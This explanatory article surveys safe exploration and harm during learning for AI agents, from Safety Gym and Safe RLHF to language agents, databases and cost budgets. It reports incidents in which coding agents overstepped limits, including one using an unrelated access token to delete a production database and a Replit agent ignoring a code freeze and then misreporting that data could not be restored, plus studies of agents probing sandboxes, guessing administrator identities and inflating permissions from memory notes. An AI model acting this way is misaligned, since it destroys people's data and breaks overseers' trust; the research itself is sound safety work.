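| AgentDojo | No, a check of the result | No | No | Yes, if the attack succeeds | No |
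| BOA | No, one verdict per path | No | No | Yes, if the path is unsafe | No |
| ClawsBench | No, a comparison of before and after | No | No | Yes, in the 24 safety tasks | Only by looking around within a run |
| SEABench | No, one verdict per task | No | Yes, the agent's instructions, memory or procedures | Not during the learning tasks | Not from feedback, which covers only task completion |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | For each email, in the running total | No | Yes, the agent's memory | Yes, in the running total | Only from its memory of past messages |

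None of the six tests sets a limit on harm, and none uses total harm over repeated attempts as its main result. Only Al-Tawaha and colleagues give a running total, and they use it to show why they chose another method. The field had at least 40 tests by March 2026, so others may well keep such a total.

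## Why harm during learning stopped being measured

Nobody seems to have announced a decision to stop measuring the harm that agents do while they learn. Published work gives two reasons for paying less attention to it. Training in a simulator breaks nothing, and some safety researchers consider an agent's mistakes less urgent than deliberate harm. Three other explanations are inferences. Deployed language models no longer learn the way earlier agents did, harm in a browser or a shell is hard to quantify, and the researchers who test language agents may not have known about the work on simulated robots.

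### Weights that no longer change

When a language agent with frozen weights deletes the wrong file, the mistake doesn't improve the agent the way broken vases improved the household robot. A tester who wants to know what customers face can therefore test the released model and ignore how it was trained. In a discussion of Safety Gym on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that safe exploration matters most when an agent learns online, because it might then crash a real car to get more data about crashes.

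Safety Gym counted harm during training, and language models still go through training. A released model's weights are frozen, so tests of it can't measure harm during learning, but that doesn't explain why developers would omit this harm from their reports on training.

The explanation also assumes that one attempt has no effect on the next. Aray, a contributor to Safety Gym, replied to Hubinger that the boundaries between episodes are "weak and permeable" and will probably become obsolete, since people learn without them. An agent that carries notes from one task to the next already weakens these boundaries.

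### Training where nothing breaks

Ray and colleagues gave this reason in the paper that proposed the cost rate, writing that dangerous exploration is "usually not concerning" when all training happens in a simulator. They proposed the measure because they expected simulators to fail to capture very complex systems, especially those involving people, and developers to shift towards training agents directly in the real world. Their examples of possible harm included robots and power grids, but also a question-answering system that gives false answers in a medical emergency. OpenAI was more cautious in its announcement, writing that safety while learning would be important if reinforcement learning came to the real world, "whether in robotics or internet-based tasks".

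In July 2021, news came out that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, quotes Zaremba as saying that the team had expected to go very far with "self-generated data and reinforcement learning", meaning learning by trial and error.

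Real robots are also awkward to train. *AI Weekly: OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (VentureBeat, 2021) lists batteries that run down, sensors that need recalibrating and parts that break, and quotes a researcher, Togelius, who thought that "the future belongs to simulations". These complaints are about data, speed and money rather than safety, but if robots do little of their training in the real world for these reasons, they won't do much harm there while learning.

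The forecast was more accurate for internet tasks. Two years after Safety Gym, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, described a language model that answers questions by searching the web and had live web access during and after training. They warned that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model discovered it by chance.

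Nakano and colleagues dealt with the danger by restricting the model's actions instead of counting harm. The model could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links, so they judged the risk to be very low. They added that the burden of proof should be higher for giving more capable models web access, "even at train time".

By 2021, real-world training had reached the web in a very restricted form, but robot researchers were still waiting for it. In October 2023, *Safety-Gymnasium* still described it as a future development, in almost the same words as the 2019 forecast.

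This explanation has the most support of the five. It also fits the shift within constrained reinforcement learning, since Gronauer stopped scoring violations during training for the same reason. The concern remains in robotics, where a failed attempt can break something. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes constrained learning as a way to limit risk during training and exploration.

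### Harm that depends on context

In Safety Gym, the simulator measures harm from a hazard just by checking whether the robot is inside a circle. Harm from a shell command is harder to measure, because the same command to delete a folder might clear out temporary files or destroy the only copy of a company's accounts. To tell these cases apart, the environment would need information about what was in the folder, whether a backup exists and what the user wanted.

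The problem is milder for robots. Aray expected behaviour to range smoothly from wanted to unwanted, without a sharp line around accidents. A robot arm that crashes into a table has clearly had an accident, but some movements just wear the arm out faster than others.

This explanation is weaker than it seems, because tests of language agents already check whether a run did harm, using a program, a comparison of databases or another model. A developer could apply the same check to every training episode and count the harmful ones, though this would not give a cost for each step.

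The count would need a very accurate judge, however. Suppose 100 out of a million training episodes do harm, and the judge catches them all but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10,100 episodes, of which only 100 were harmful. This is less of a problem in safety tests because testers choose tasks that are likely to provoke harm, so real cases are more common.

### Safe RLHF: a limit without a count

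When no simple rule defines harm, people can judge examples of it and a network can learn from their judgements. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to text and kept most of the methods of constrained reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second network scores highly.

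A single preference judgment mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers also labelled each response, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and the labels to give harmful responses a positive number and harmless ones a negative number.

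For a prompt x and a response y, the original goal was:

maximise the expected value of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every x and y

This would rule out every response that the cost model considers harmful. Dai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead:

maximise the expected value of R(y, x), subject to (expected value of C(y, x)) + d ≤ 0

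The average cost must therefore be −d or lower. A higher d makes this limit stricter, whereas in Safety Gym it makes the limit looser. The language model trains on reward minus λ times cost, and λ adjusts automatically, as it did for the PointGoal robot. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties. Training with very high or very low penalties sacrificed one goal for the other, and even moderate penalties did worse than the adjustable one when GPT-4 judged the results.

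Averaging can hide more harm here than it did in Safety Gym, because costs can be negative. Suppose the limit d is 0, nine responses have a cost of −1 each and a tenth, harmful response has a cost of 6. The average is −0.3, so the model meets the limit. In Safety Gym, a safe step has a cost of 0, so it can't offset an unsafe one.

| | Safety Gym | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a cost | Each step of a robot | Each finished response |
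| Where the cost comes from | A fixed rule, 0 or 1 | A network trained on human judgements, positive or negative |
| Limit | Average total cost per episode | Average cost per response |
| Penalty | Adjusts during training | Adjusts during training |
| Main safety results | Violations by the final policy, and the cost rate over all of training | Harmfulness of the model after each round of training |

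Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. That drop is a large improvement in the finished model, but it doesn't measure harm during training. Their method does track the average cost throughout training, but to adjust the penalty.

Most harmful responses in training do no damage because nobody reads them. But crowdworkers read and labelled responses from the model being trained in each round. Dai and colleagues say they offered the workers regular in-person meet-ups to support their mental health. The number of harmful responses the workers had to read would be a reasonable measure of harm during learning. The paper comes close to reporting this number by charting the safety labels from each round, but it presents the chart as a description of the data.

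Learned costs also contain errors. In the second and third rounds, the cost model wrongly labeled about 15% of test responses as safe or unsafe. The method covers only single responses, not conversations or actions taken with tools.

Later versions mostly changed how the limit works. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates the constraint in Safety Gym's form, as an expected cost of at most d. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical safety test, but applies it to the trained model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the weights frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

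In November 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues returned to safety during training in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy models produced partway through training, while a Lagrangian penalty is still adjusting. They therefore require every model that runs during training to meet the limit, including the slightly altered copies their method tests to find which way to change the weights.

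Their method adds a term to the reward that pushes the model away from the limit. The strength of the push is proportional to 1/margin, where the *margin* is the distance between the model's average score and the limit, so the push is 25 times as strong at a margin of 0.02 as at 0.5. The method also keeps each update small enough not to cross the limit. It has to start from a model that is already within the limit, and its guarantee holds with high probability.

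In experiments that included a language model, the method stayed within the limit throughout, while a Lagrangian method repeatedly exceeded it but came closer to the best possible reward. The guarantee may also require many human judgements, because one term in the bound on their number grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters. Ten times as many parameters make that term 100,000 times as large. Chen and colleagues still limit an average for each model, not the total harm over the whole run.

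### Misuse, deception and mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the clearest published reason for concentrating on other dangers. It distinguishes misuse by a person from misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It also describes *mistakes*, in which the AI doesn't know that its actions will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. This category is very close to the safe exploration problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

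Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes out of their paper's scope. They argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work as well for AI mistakes as for human ones because no adversary is involved. They still suggest precautions, such as checking an agent's actions before they take effect and releasing systems in stages. Their argument covers only harm severe enough to affect humanity significantly, so it doesn't justify ignoring smaller harms such as deleted files or leaked emails.

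Hubinger also argued that if an agent has its own goals, and a mistake is something the agent itself didn't intend, then avoiding mistakes is "just a capabilities problem" and better agents will make fewer of them. Hubinger still thought existing work on safe exploration was useful.

Greater capability doesn't always help, though. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on language models trained in some of the AI Safety Gridworlds. In one gridworld, the models never found the safe path around a penalised tile. They understood the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so they didn't explore the alternatives. Models with 14 billion parameters did no better than models with 1.5 billion.

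Catalogues of safety tests give mixed evidence on whether testers have moved on to other subjects. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes many tests of harmful tool use and of users with hostile intentions. But Li, Fung and colleagues rate coverage of tool misuse and unsafe actions as high, and coverage of direct misuse and injected instructions as only moderate. Testers evidently still look for unsafe actions, but in finished models, so a change of subject can't be the whole reason they stopped measuring harm during learning.

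### Were the researchers strangers to each other?

Overlapping authorship suggests that the two groups were still in touch and that the people who test language agents knew about the cost rate. *Safety-Gymnasium* and *Safe RLHF* came out in the same month and share at least four authors, including Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang. These researchers knew Safety Gym well, yet their main results for both robots and text concern trained models.

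OpenAI's work shows similar connections. When OpenAI announced Safety Gym, it thanked Jacob Hilton for feedback on the paper, and he later helped lead the WebGPT project. The WebGPT paper thanks Alex Ray, the first author of the Safety Gym paper, and credits William Saunders, who had worked on the Blocker for Atari games, with key contributions to the project's code.

Some recent papers cite research on both safe exploration and language agents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* cites Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes and García and Fernández's survey, as well as ReAct and Reflexion, two well-known methods for language agents. A few papers can't rule out a wider separation between the fields, but in the work most relevant here, ignorance of safe exploration research is an unlikely explanation for why harm during learning went unmeasured.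 Safety Gym's outdated software can't be the main reason either, because *Safety-Gymnasium* provided a working replacement.

### If the sandbox is sealed

The best argument for no longer counting harm during training is that training in a sealed sandbox does no harm. If an agent deletes simulated files, nobody loses anything. On this view, making the agent more careful during training might only slow its learning, and testing the final model measures the harm that people will face.

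The argument is sound if the sandbox is sealed, which is a demanding condition. The agent's actions must have no effect outside the sandbox, but even WebGPT sent queries to a real search engine. The agent must also be unable to get out, and in ClawsBench several agents probed the software around them. The process must not put the people involved at risk, as it did the crowdworkers who read harmful text. Finally, nobody may use a half-trained model for real work.

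Two further conditions apply after training. The agent has to stop learning before release, or its later mistakes will happen among its users. The final test also has to resemble the agent's real work. Even a dangerous household robot, for example, would look harmless if it were tested in an empty room.

If the training environment is imperfectly sealed, the expected number of real incidents is the number of harmful actions in training multiplied by the share that have an effect outside. Suppose a training run has 10 million episodes and the agent takes one harmful action in 1% of them, or 100,000. If one in 100,000 of those actions has a real effect, the developer should expect one real incident. The number of harmful actions makes no difference if the share is exactly zero, but if the share is merely small, a developer who hasn't counted the harmful actions can't tell whether to expect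 one incident or a hundred.

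## How language agents with frozen weights explore within a task

Like the household robot that kept a record of its breakages, a language agent with frozen weights can learn during a task through its context. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, write its choice of action as

aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ, g)

Here g is the goal and Hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to step t. The policy π stays the same, but the history grows by one action and one result at every step, so the policy can choose differently at step 40 than at step 4. *In-context exploration* means trying actions and adapting to their results in this way.

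### Learning through the context

Ye and colleagues let an agent explore a simulated bedroom. It picked up a book and then tried to pick up a laptop, but the second command failed. It put the book down, took the laptop, and later wrote in its summary that it could carry only one object at a time. An agent trained only to complete tasks did much worse in a simulated kitchen. It tried to cool a mug with the fridge while standing somewhere else and got the reply "Nothing happens". Although this reply was in its context, it repeated the command until its 100 steps ran out.

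Agents often learn this way when a command fails and they try again. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, studied coding agents on a shared computing cluster at Harvard. When a job had run out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But agents usually lost what they had learned when the session ended. Among users whose agents had failures, 57% had at least one failure recur in the same form on another occasion.

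An agent can keep a lesson by writing it down. *MetaAct* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, where the agent must focus on the thermometer before the object it is measuring. One irreversible failure is enough to reveal this rule. A note about it makes the mistake less likely but leaves the wrong action available, so MetaAct turns such lessons into code that blocks the action. Other agents save whole procedures that worked. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how reflections and skill libraries turn feedback into strategies for later tasks.

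An agent can also search over branches. It tries several continuations from the same point, compares the results and carries on from the best one. It must be able to restore the starting point before each try, which is easy in a game and hard in a company's live systems.

### How well models explore

Early language models explored badly. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gave models a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time, and the models had to discover this by pressing them.

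A player who settles on one button too soon can do badly in this game. Suppose a player presses each button once and from then on always presses the one with the best average. The best button pays nothing on its first press with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others pays on its first press with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87. Both happen about 35% of the time. The player then never presses the best button again, because its average stays at zero while another button's average stays above zero.

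GPT-4 often failed in much the same way. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, it chose the best button only a handful of times. Only one of the combinations of model and prompt that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried explored satisfactorily. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, gave it a table of each button's average so far, and let it reason step by step.

Later models still tended to settle on a solution early. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that deliberately included mediocre solutions that were easy to find. In one task, models had 36 queries to find the highest reward in a tree where the branches that looked best at first soon stopped improving. GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum on average, while a few lines of code that mixed random exploration with a preference for promising branches reached 94%.

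Ye and colleagues measured exploration directly by giving agents up to 100 steps in simulated worlds with no task and calculating the share of places, objects and possible actions each discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% on average and GPT-4.1 discovered 49.3%. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, discovered 28.5%, which fell to 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion. Alternating that training with training that rewarded exploration made the model better at its tasks too.

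Feedback from the environment can greatly improve a model's accuracy. *ExplorationBench* (2026) puts models in artificial worlds whose hidden rules contradict what the models would expect. In one of these worlds, the best attempt reached 89.0% accuracy after four rounds of exploration, while models that had as many turns but no feedback got between 0.5% and 11.0%. Performance varied a lot between attempts and worlds. Physical exploration is harder, at least for models that haven't trained for it. In a robot task in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than a policy trained to explore at finding a peg and inserting it into a hole. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that agents in unfamiliar games more often reuse strategies that have worked, while people try more varied ones.

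These experiments reward agents for finding things out and penalize mistakes only with lost points or steps. Ye and colleagues instruct agents: "Do not assume how an action behaves -- execute it and observe the actual result." They also ask agents to track which actions are irreversible. An agent that follows both instructions discovers that an action is irreversible by taking it. The scoring also requires this, since an agent gets credit for a possible action only after carrying it out. This is harmless in a simulated kitchen, and Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring and human oversight for real use. *Meta-TTL* (2026), which learns instructions for agents that improve over repeated attempts, produced a more cautious instruction to treat untested interactions as "potentially lethal, trapping, timed, one-way, or costly".

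### Ten attempts on a live database

A company asks an agent to delete test records from its live customer database, one region per night for ten nights. The test records share a status code, but the agent doesn't know which one. It keeps notes from night to night. An attempt succeeds if the agent deletes all the test records in that night's region and nothing else. Each real customer record it deletes adds 1 to the cost.

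One agent reads the documentation. It runs out of time on the first two nights without deleting anything, then finds the right code and succeeds on the other eight.

Another agent guesses which code marks the records it should delete. On the first night it deletes every record with code 7, all 40 of them genuine customers. The billing team complains in the morning, and the agent makes a note. On the second night it tries code 4 and deletes 12 more genuine customers. On the third night it tries code 9, which is correct, and succeeds from then on.

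| Measure | Agent that reads | Agent that guesses | Does a test that resets everything before each run show it? | Does a test after the tenth night show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total cost | 0 | 52 | No | No |
| First-attempt cost | 0 | 40 | Yes, if it checks for harm | No |

A tester who restores the database and erases the notes before each of ten runs sees only first attempts. The agent that reads fails all ten but deletes no customers. The agent that guesses, if it always starts with code 7, deletes 40 customers each time. A tester who gives one verdict per run would call the guessing agent unsafe in all ten, which is a useful warning. But an agent that never learned from its mistakes would get the same result, even though it would delete 400 customers on the live database and the guessing agent would delete 52.

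Both agents get a perfect score if the tester instead waits until after the tenth night and leaves the notes in place, which is equivalent to testing a robot's final policy.

Whether the 52 customer records are permanently lost depends partly on the database, because a careless command that can be undone in a few minutes on one system can permanently destroy a company's records on another. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports nearly 9,500 trials of small open models on nine database systems. On Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, the agents caused no permanent loss of protected records in 432 trials. On MySQL and SQLite, they caused such losses in 15% of trials. These figures overstate the harm, because more than half of the losses across all systems involved only a backup copy, and the experimenters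 had cleared a MySQL log that might have helped to restore the data.

### What agents have destroyed on real systems

Zheng and colleagues recorded the commands that agents and people issued on the Harvard cluster between 7 July and 1 August 2026. Agents issued far more of the commands that can destroy work:

| Command | Times issued by agents | Per agent user | Times issued by people | Per human user |
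|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files without asking (`rm -f`) | 23,655 | 100.7 | 5,458 | 17.8 |
| Stop a running process | 5,612 | 40.1 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Discard uncommitted changes or untracked files (`git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd`) | 1,726 | 8.3 | 141 | 4.5 |

Another command deletes a folder whose name is stored in a variable. In 3.5% of its uses, the variable was empty, so the command pointed at the top of the file system. Current Linux systems normally refuse the command in that case, but the agent had not checked what it was about to delete.

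The table shows how many commands were issued, which doesn't measure how much harm they did. Many of the deleted files were probably temporary ones that the agents had made themselves. Agents also issued commands about 20 times as fast as people, so deletions may well have been a smaller share of agents' commands than of people's. People who use agents may also do different work from people who don't.

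A command that looks alarming can be harmless. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that dropped tables from production databases, but the tables were temporary ones that a developer had just created and meant to rebuild, so no production data was lost. The developers had switched off approval for individual commands because the interruptions slowed them down, so nothing would have stopped an agent that picked the wrong table.

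In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when its credentials failed. According to Kaya and colleagues, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The backups were on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The hosting provider, Railway, later recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions.

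PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway let a single call delete a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the token worked across environments.

In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told the user, the founder of the software community SaaStr, that the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback feature restored it.

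*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents, 72 of which caused harm outside research or testing. Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of those 72. A catalogue can't show how often agents cause incidents, because nobody records the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Notes that make an agent less careful

In the database example, the guessing agent's notes make it safer. But notes can also make an agent more dangerous, even if every task that produced them was harmless.

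Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models a memory of ordinary web and household tasks, then tested them with harmful requests. All seven became less safe. On one web test, the share of harmful requests GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% without the memory to 50% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 17% to 23%. GPT-4o behaved worse when it retrieved more memories at a time.

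To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed close to their starting levels. They argue that memories of completed tasks record how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that the safety of a simulated customer service agent stayed stable for dozens of rounds, then collapsed at round 60.

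Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, traced the problem to particular notes. They gave an agent a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. In a new session, it faced a high-stakes task, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

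Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in fewer than 1% of episodes without notes and in 35% to 81% with them, depending on the model and type of task. The notes usually dropped the context, so a permission to delete one file became a rule such as "Just proceed". Of 599 notes, 93% recorded a broader permission than the user had given. Careful wording would not fully solve the problem, because full transcripts of the original chores also raised the rates, to between 10% and 60%.

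These agents resemble the household robot that trained in an empty room. They learned to skip checks in situations where this did no harm, and kept skipping them in situations where it did.

### Whether this counts as safe exploration

Some of what agents do is plainly exploration. If an agent runs a command to see what happens and the command deletes something, exploration caused the harm. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, agents had to remove a table they didn't have permission to remove. They guessed administrator identities in 127 of 288 trials. The database refused every guess, but the agents were still using trial and error on a system that another agent might have damaged.

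The main objection is that a language model starts with prior knowledge. It has read a great deal about databases and doesn't need to drop a table to learn what that does, whereas a robot that has never touched a vase can't know that it breaks. Many accidents therefore look more like errors of judgement than exploration. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* attributes 27 incidents to agents that went beyond their task, 25 to agents that acted on the wrong target, and 27 to powerful actions that nobody had to confirm. Replit's agent had been told to change nothing, so what it did is better described as disobedience than exploration. The deletion at PocketOS was a single careless act, and there is no sign that the agent made the call to learn something or later did anything better as a result.

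Accidents often depend on local facts, though, which general knowledge doesn't cover. An agent can know what deleting a volume does without knowing that, in one company's setup, the volume also held the backups. The definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* depends on what the agent doesn't yet know, and doesn't require it to be running an experiment. Under that broader reading, acting on the wrong target through ignorance counts as exploration, but ignoring a code freeze does not.

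Some of these accidents also happened because the agent explored too little. In a third of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, the agent could have found the problem by running an optional check, without asking anyone. When it had notes from the coding chores, it often skipped this check. Reading a configuration file or listing a volume's contents is also exploration, and it is almost always harmless. An agent that did more of this would need fewer risky experiments.

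A more practical test is whether the harm falls with experience. The guessing agent deletes 40 customers, then 12, then none, and only a running total captures the harm it did while learning. An agent that picks the wrong table once in every hundred tasks, whatever its notes contain, has a constant error rate, which a conventional test with resets can estimate. The Harvard counts don't show which pattern destructive commands follow. The agents there learned from memory errors within a session but often repeated earlier failures in the next one.

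### Predicting what an action will do

SafeDreamer, the robot agent described earlier, avoided some accidents by predicting them first. A language agent could similarly use a model that predicts how a tool will respond. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Editing World Model* that this is hard to do well because the response depends on information the model doesn't have. The output of a shell command, for example, depends on the files and programs on the machine where it runs.

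One approach trains a separate model to check each action before the agent takes it. The model labels the action as critical to the task, exploratory or "noisy", meaning unlikely to help, and rewrites the noisy ones. On 3,000 test decisions, it scored 70.5% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms for each label. The best general-purpose model tested scored 59.9%. Agents that used the trained model also completed more of their tasks.

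But the labels describe whether an action advances the task, not whether it causes harm. An action that breaks a constraint may be labeled noisy, but a deletion that completes the task faster could be labeled critical. Prediction also fails when the agent lacks a fact about its environment. For example, a model might correctly predict that a command will delete 40 records without knowing that they belong to real customers. A wrong prediction about a payment or an email becomes apparent only after the payment or email has been sent.

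### Labelling actions by whether they can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, from R0 to R4. R0 is for actions that only read. An action belongs in R1 if the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a small difference to remain if the person responsible accepts it. Destructive actions within a closed system go into R3 by default. R4 includes anything sent to outsiders and any action the system doesn't recognise. The software asks a person before every action in R2 or above.

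This is a practical version of Moldovan and Abbeel's idea that a safe agent can always return to where it started. People and an AI assistant have labelled the tools in advance, so the agent doesn't have to calculate a way back. The published list covers 536 tools, of which 333 are in R0 and 115 in R4.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see where the software would have requested approval. They could trace a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the software would have requested approval before that action in every one. A simpler rule requiring approval before any change would have caught 18. The software would have caught the other 11 because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible data leak.

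The drawback was 1,904 requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs, or about one for every five tool calls. Frequent requests lead people to switch approvals off, as the developers in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* did, or to tell the agent to stop asking, as Liang and colleagues' users did.

The labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 labels with AI help, only 75 of the ratings matched the list. One test showed that undoing a Git commit, which the list puts in R1, doesn't fully restore the earlier state if the commit was made during an unfinished merge.

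Even a correct label doesn't cover every harm. Restoring a file from a saved copy can erase what a colleague has since written in it. Deleting a sent message doesn't make its readers forget it, and a refund may not undo everything that followed from a payment. For these actions, the label helps only if it prompts the agent to ask permission before acting. The person asked must also know enough to judge the request. If the guessing agent asked to delete every record with code 7, a manager who didn't know the codes either might well agree.

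### Letting the agent practise on a copy

Agents could also experiment on a *branch*, an isolated copy of live data that shares unchanged data with the original. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent creates a branch, changes something, checks the result, and either keeps or discards the branch. The agent can delete any number of records on the branch without affecting the originals.

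Current databases can't do this at the speed agents need. Ang and colleagues tested five of them with workloads that create hundreds or thousands of short-lived branches, and none completed the benchmark. In a tree search with 1,000 steps, the database service Neon completed 3% of the steps before it reached its limit on simultaneous branches. DoltgreSQL completed 17% in two hours.

An agent also changes more than the database. If a program has stored facts about the old version of a table, branching only the table leaves the program with outdated information. Ang and colleagues are building software that copies files, memory and running programs together. In early results, it saved a file system's state in 66 milliseconds, while a standard container took 11 seconds for 2 gigabytes.

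A copy of a company's systems doesn't include its customers or its bank, so an email sent from a branch still arrives and a payment still goes through. Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services could offer versions of their own, or that the environment could imitate them with recorded responses or predictive models. Imitation would prevent the harm but could also remove the feedback. The guessing agent found out about its first mistake because the billing team complained. On a private copy, nobody would have complained, and the agent might have gone on to delete the same 40 customers from the live database.

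## Cost budgets for learning in context

The agent that guessed which records to delete got safer over three nights, but nothing limited how many customers it could delete before then. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds such a limit for small simulated robots. The robots learn by *in-context reinforcement learning* (ICRL), improving over repeated attempts from a history of actions and rewards held in context while their weights stay frozen. Moeini and colleagues knew of no earlier work on the safety of ICRL.

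### Training a network to learn

Suppose the household robot gets 50 attempts in an unfamiliar room and keeps a record of them. It can learn from that record without weight updates because earlier training in many other rooms taught it to use such records.

Researchers train these networks in two ways. In *algorithm distillation*, they run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, save the full history of each run, and train a network to predict the next action from the history so far. Later episodes are usually better than earlier ones, so to predict well, the network has to act a little better than the record it has just read. It therefore learns to imitate the improvement as well as the finished skill.

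The model can also imitate the early accidents in the saved histories. The safe version, Safe AD, therefore labels every step in those histories with the reward and the cost still to come in that episode. At test time the user sets these labels, for example to a high reward and a low cost.

The other way is reinforcement learning over many tasks. The network makes a series of attempts at one task before moving on to another, and training reinforces whatever raises its reward over the series. This includes exploring in the first attempt if that leads to better results later, so the network can develop its own way of learning without an algorithm to copy. A common hypothesis, with some theoretical support, is that such a network carries out something like a reinforcement learning algorithm each time it processes its history.

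### A limit on every attempt

Write G_k for the total reward in attempt k and C_k for the total cost. For K attempts at a new task and a budget d, Moeini and colleagues set this problem:

maximise the expected value of G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K,

subject to (expected value of C_k) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K

The limit applies to every attempt, including the first, when the agent knows least. In Safety Gym, training passed through thousands of policies that could break the limit. Here a single policy does all the learning at test time, so a limit on that policy covers the learning too. The limit also caps the expected total harm at K × d, which is 250 for 50 attempts with a budget of 5 each.

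The standard way to enforce 50 limits is to use 50 Lagrange multipliers, one for each attempt. But the designer would then have to fix the number of attempts in advance, and if some training runs were shorter, the later multipliers would get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. A single multiplier λ avoids this, but in its simplest form it also penalises attempts that are already within budget. Moeini and colleagues therefore penalise only the excess, and train the agent to maximise

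expected total reward − λ × (sum over all attempts of any expected cost above d)

Suppose the budget is 5 and three attempts have expected costs of 9, 6 and 2. The excesses are 4, 1 and 0, so the penalty is 5λ. If the three unused units in the last attempt counted as a credit, the penalty would be 2λ, and a low-cost third attempt would partly offset a high-cost first one. The multiplier λ changes in proportion to the worst attempt's excess, here 4, so it keeps rising until every attempt is within budget.

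Moeini and colleagues call the method SCARED. They prove that if the process settles, it settles on a solution to the original problem, under certain conditions, such as that some policy can meet the limit. They do not prove that it always settles.

The agent also receives its remaining budget as an input. This value starts each attempt at d and falls with every cost, so two collisions reduce a budget of 5 to 3. Training uses many different budgets, so the network can learn to take more risks when more of the budget remains. A user can then change the budget without retraining the agent.

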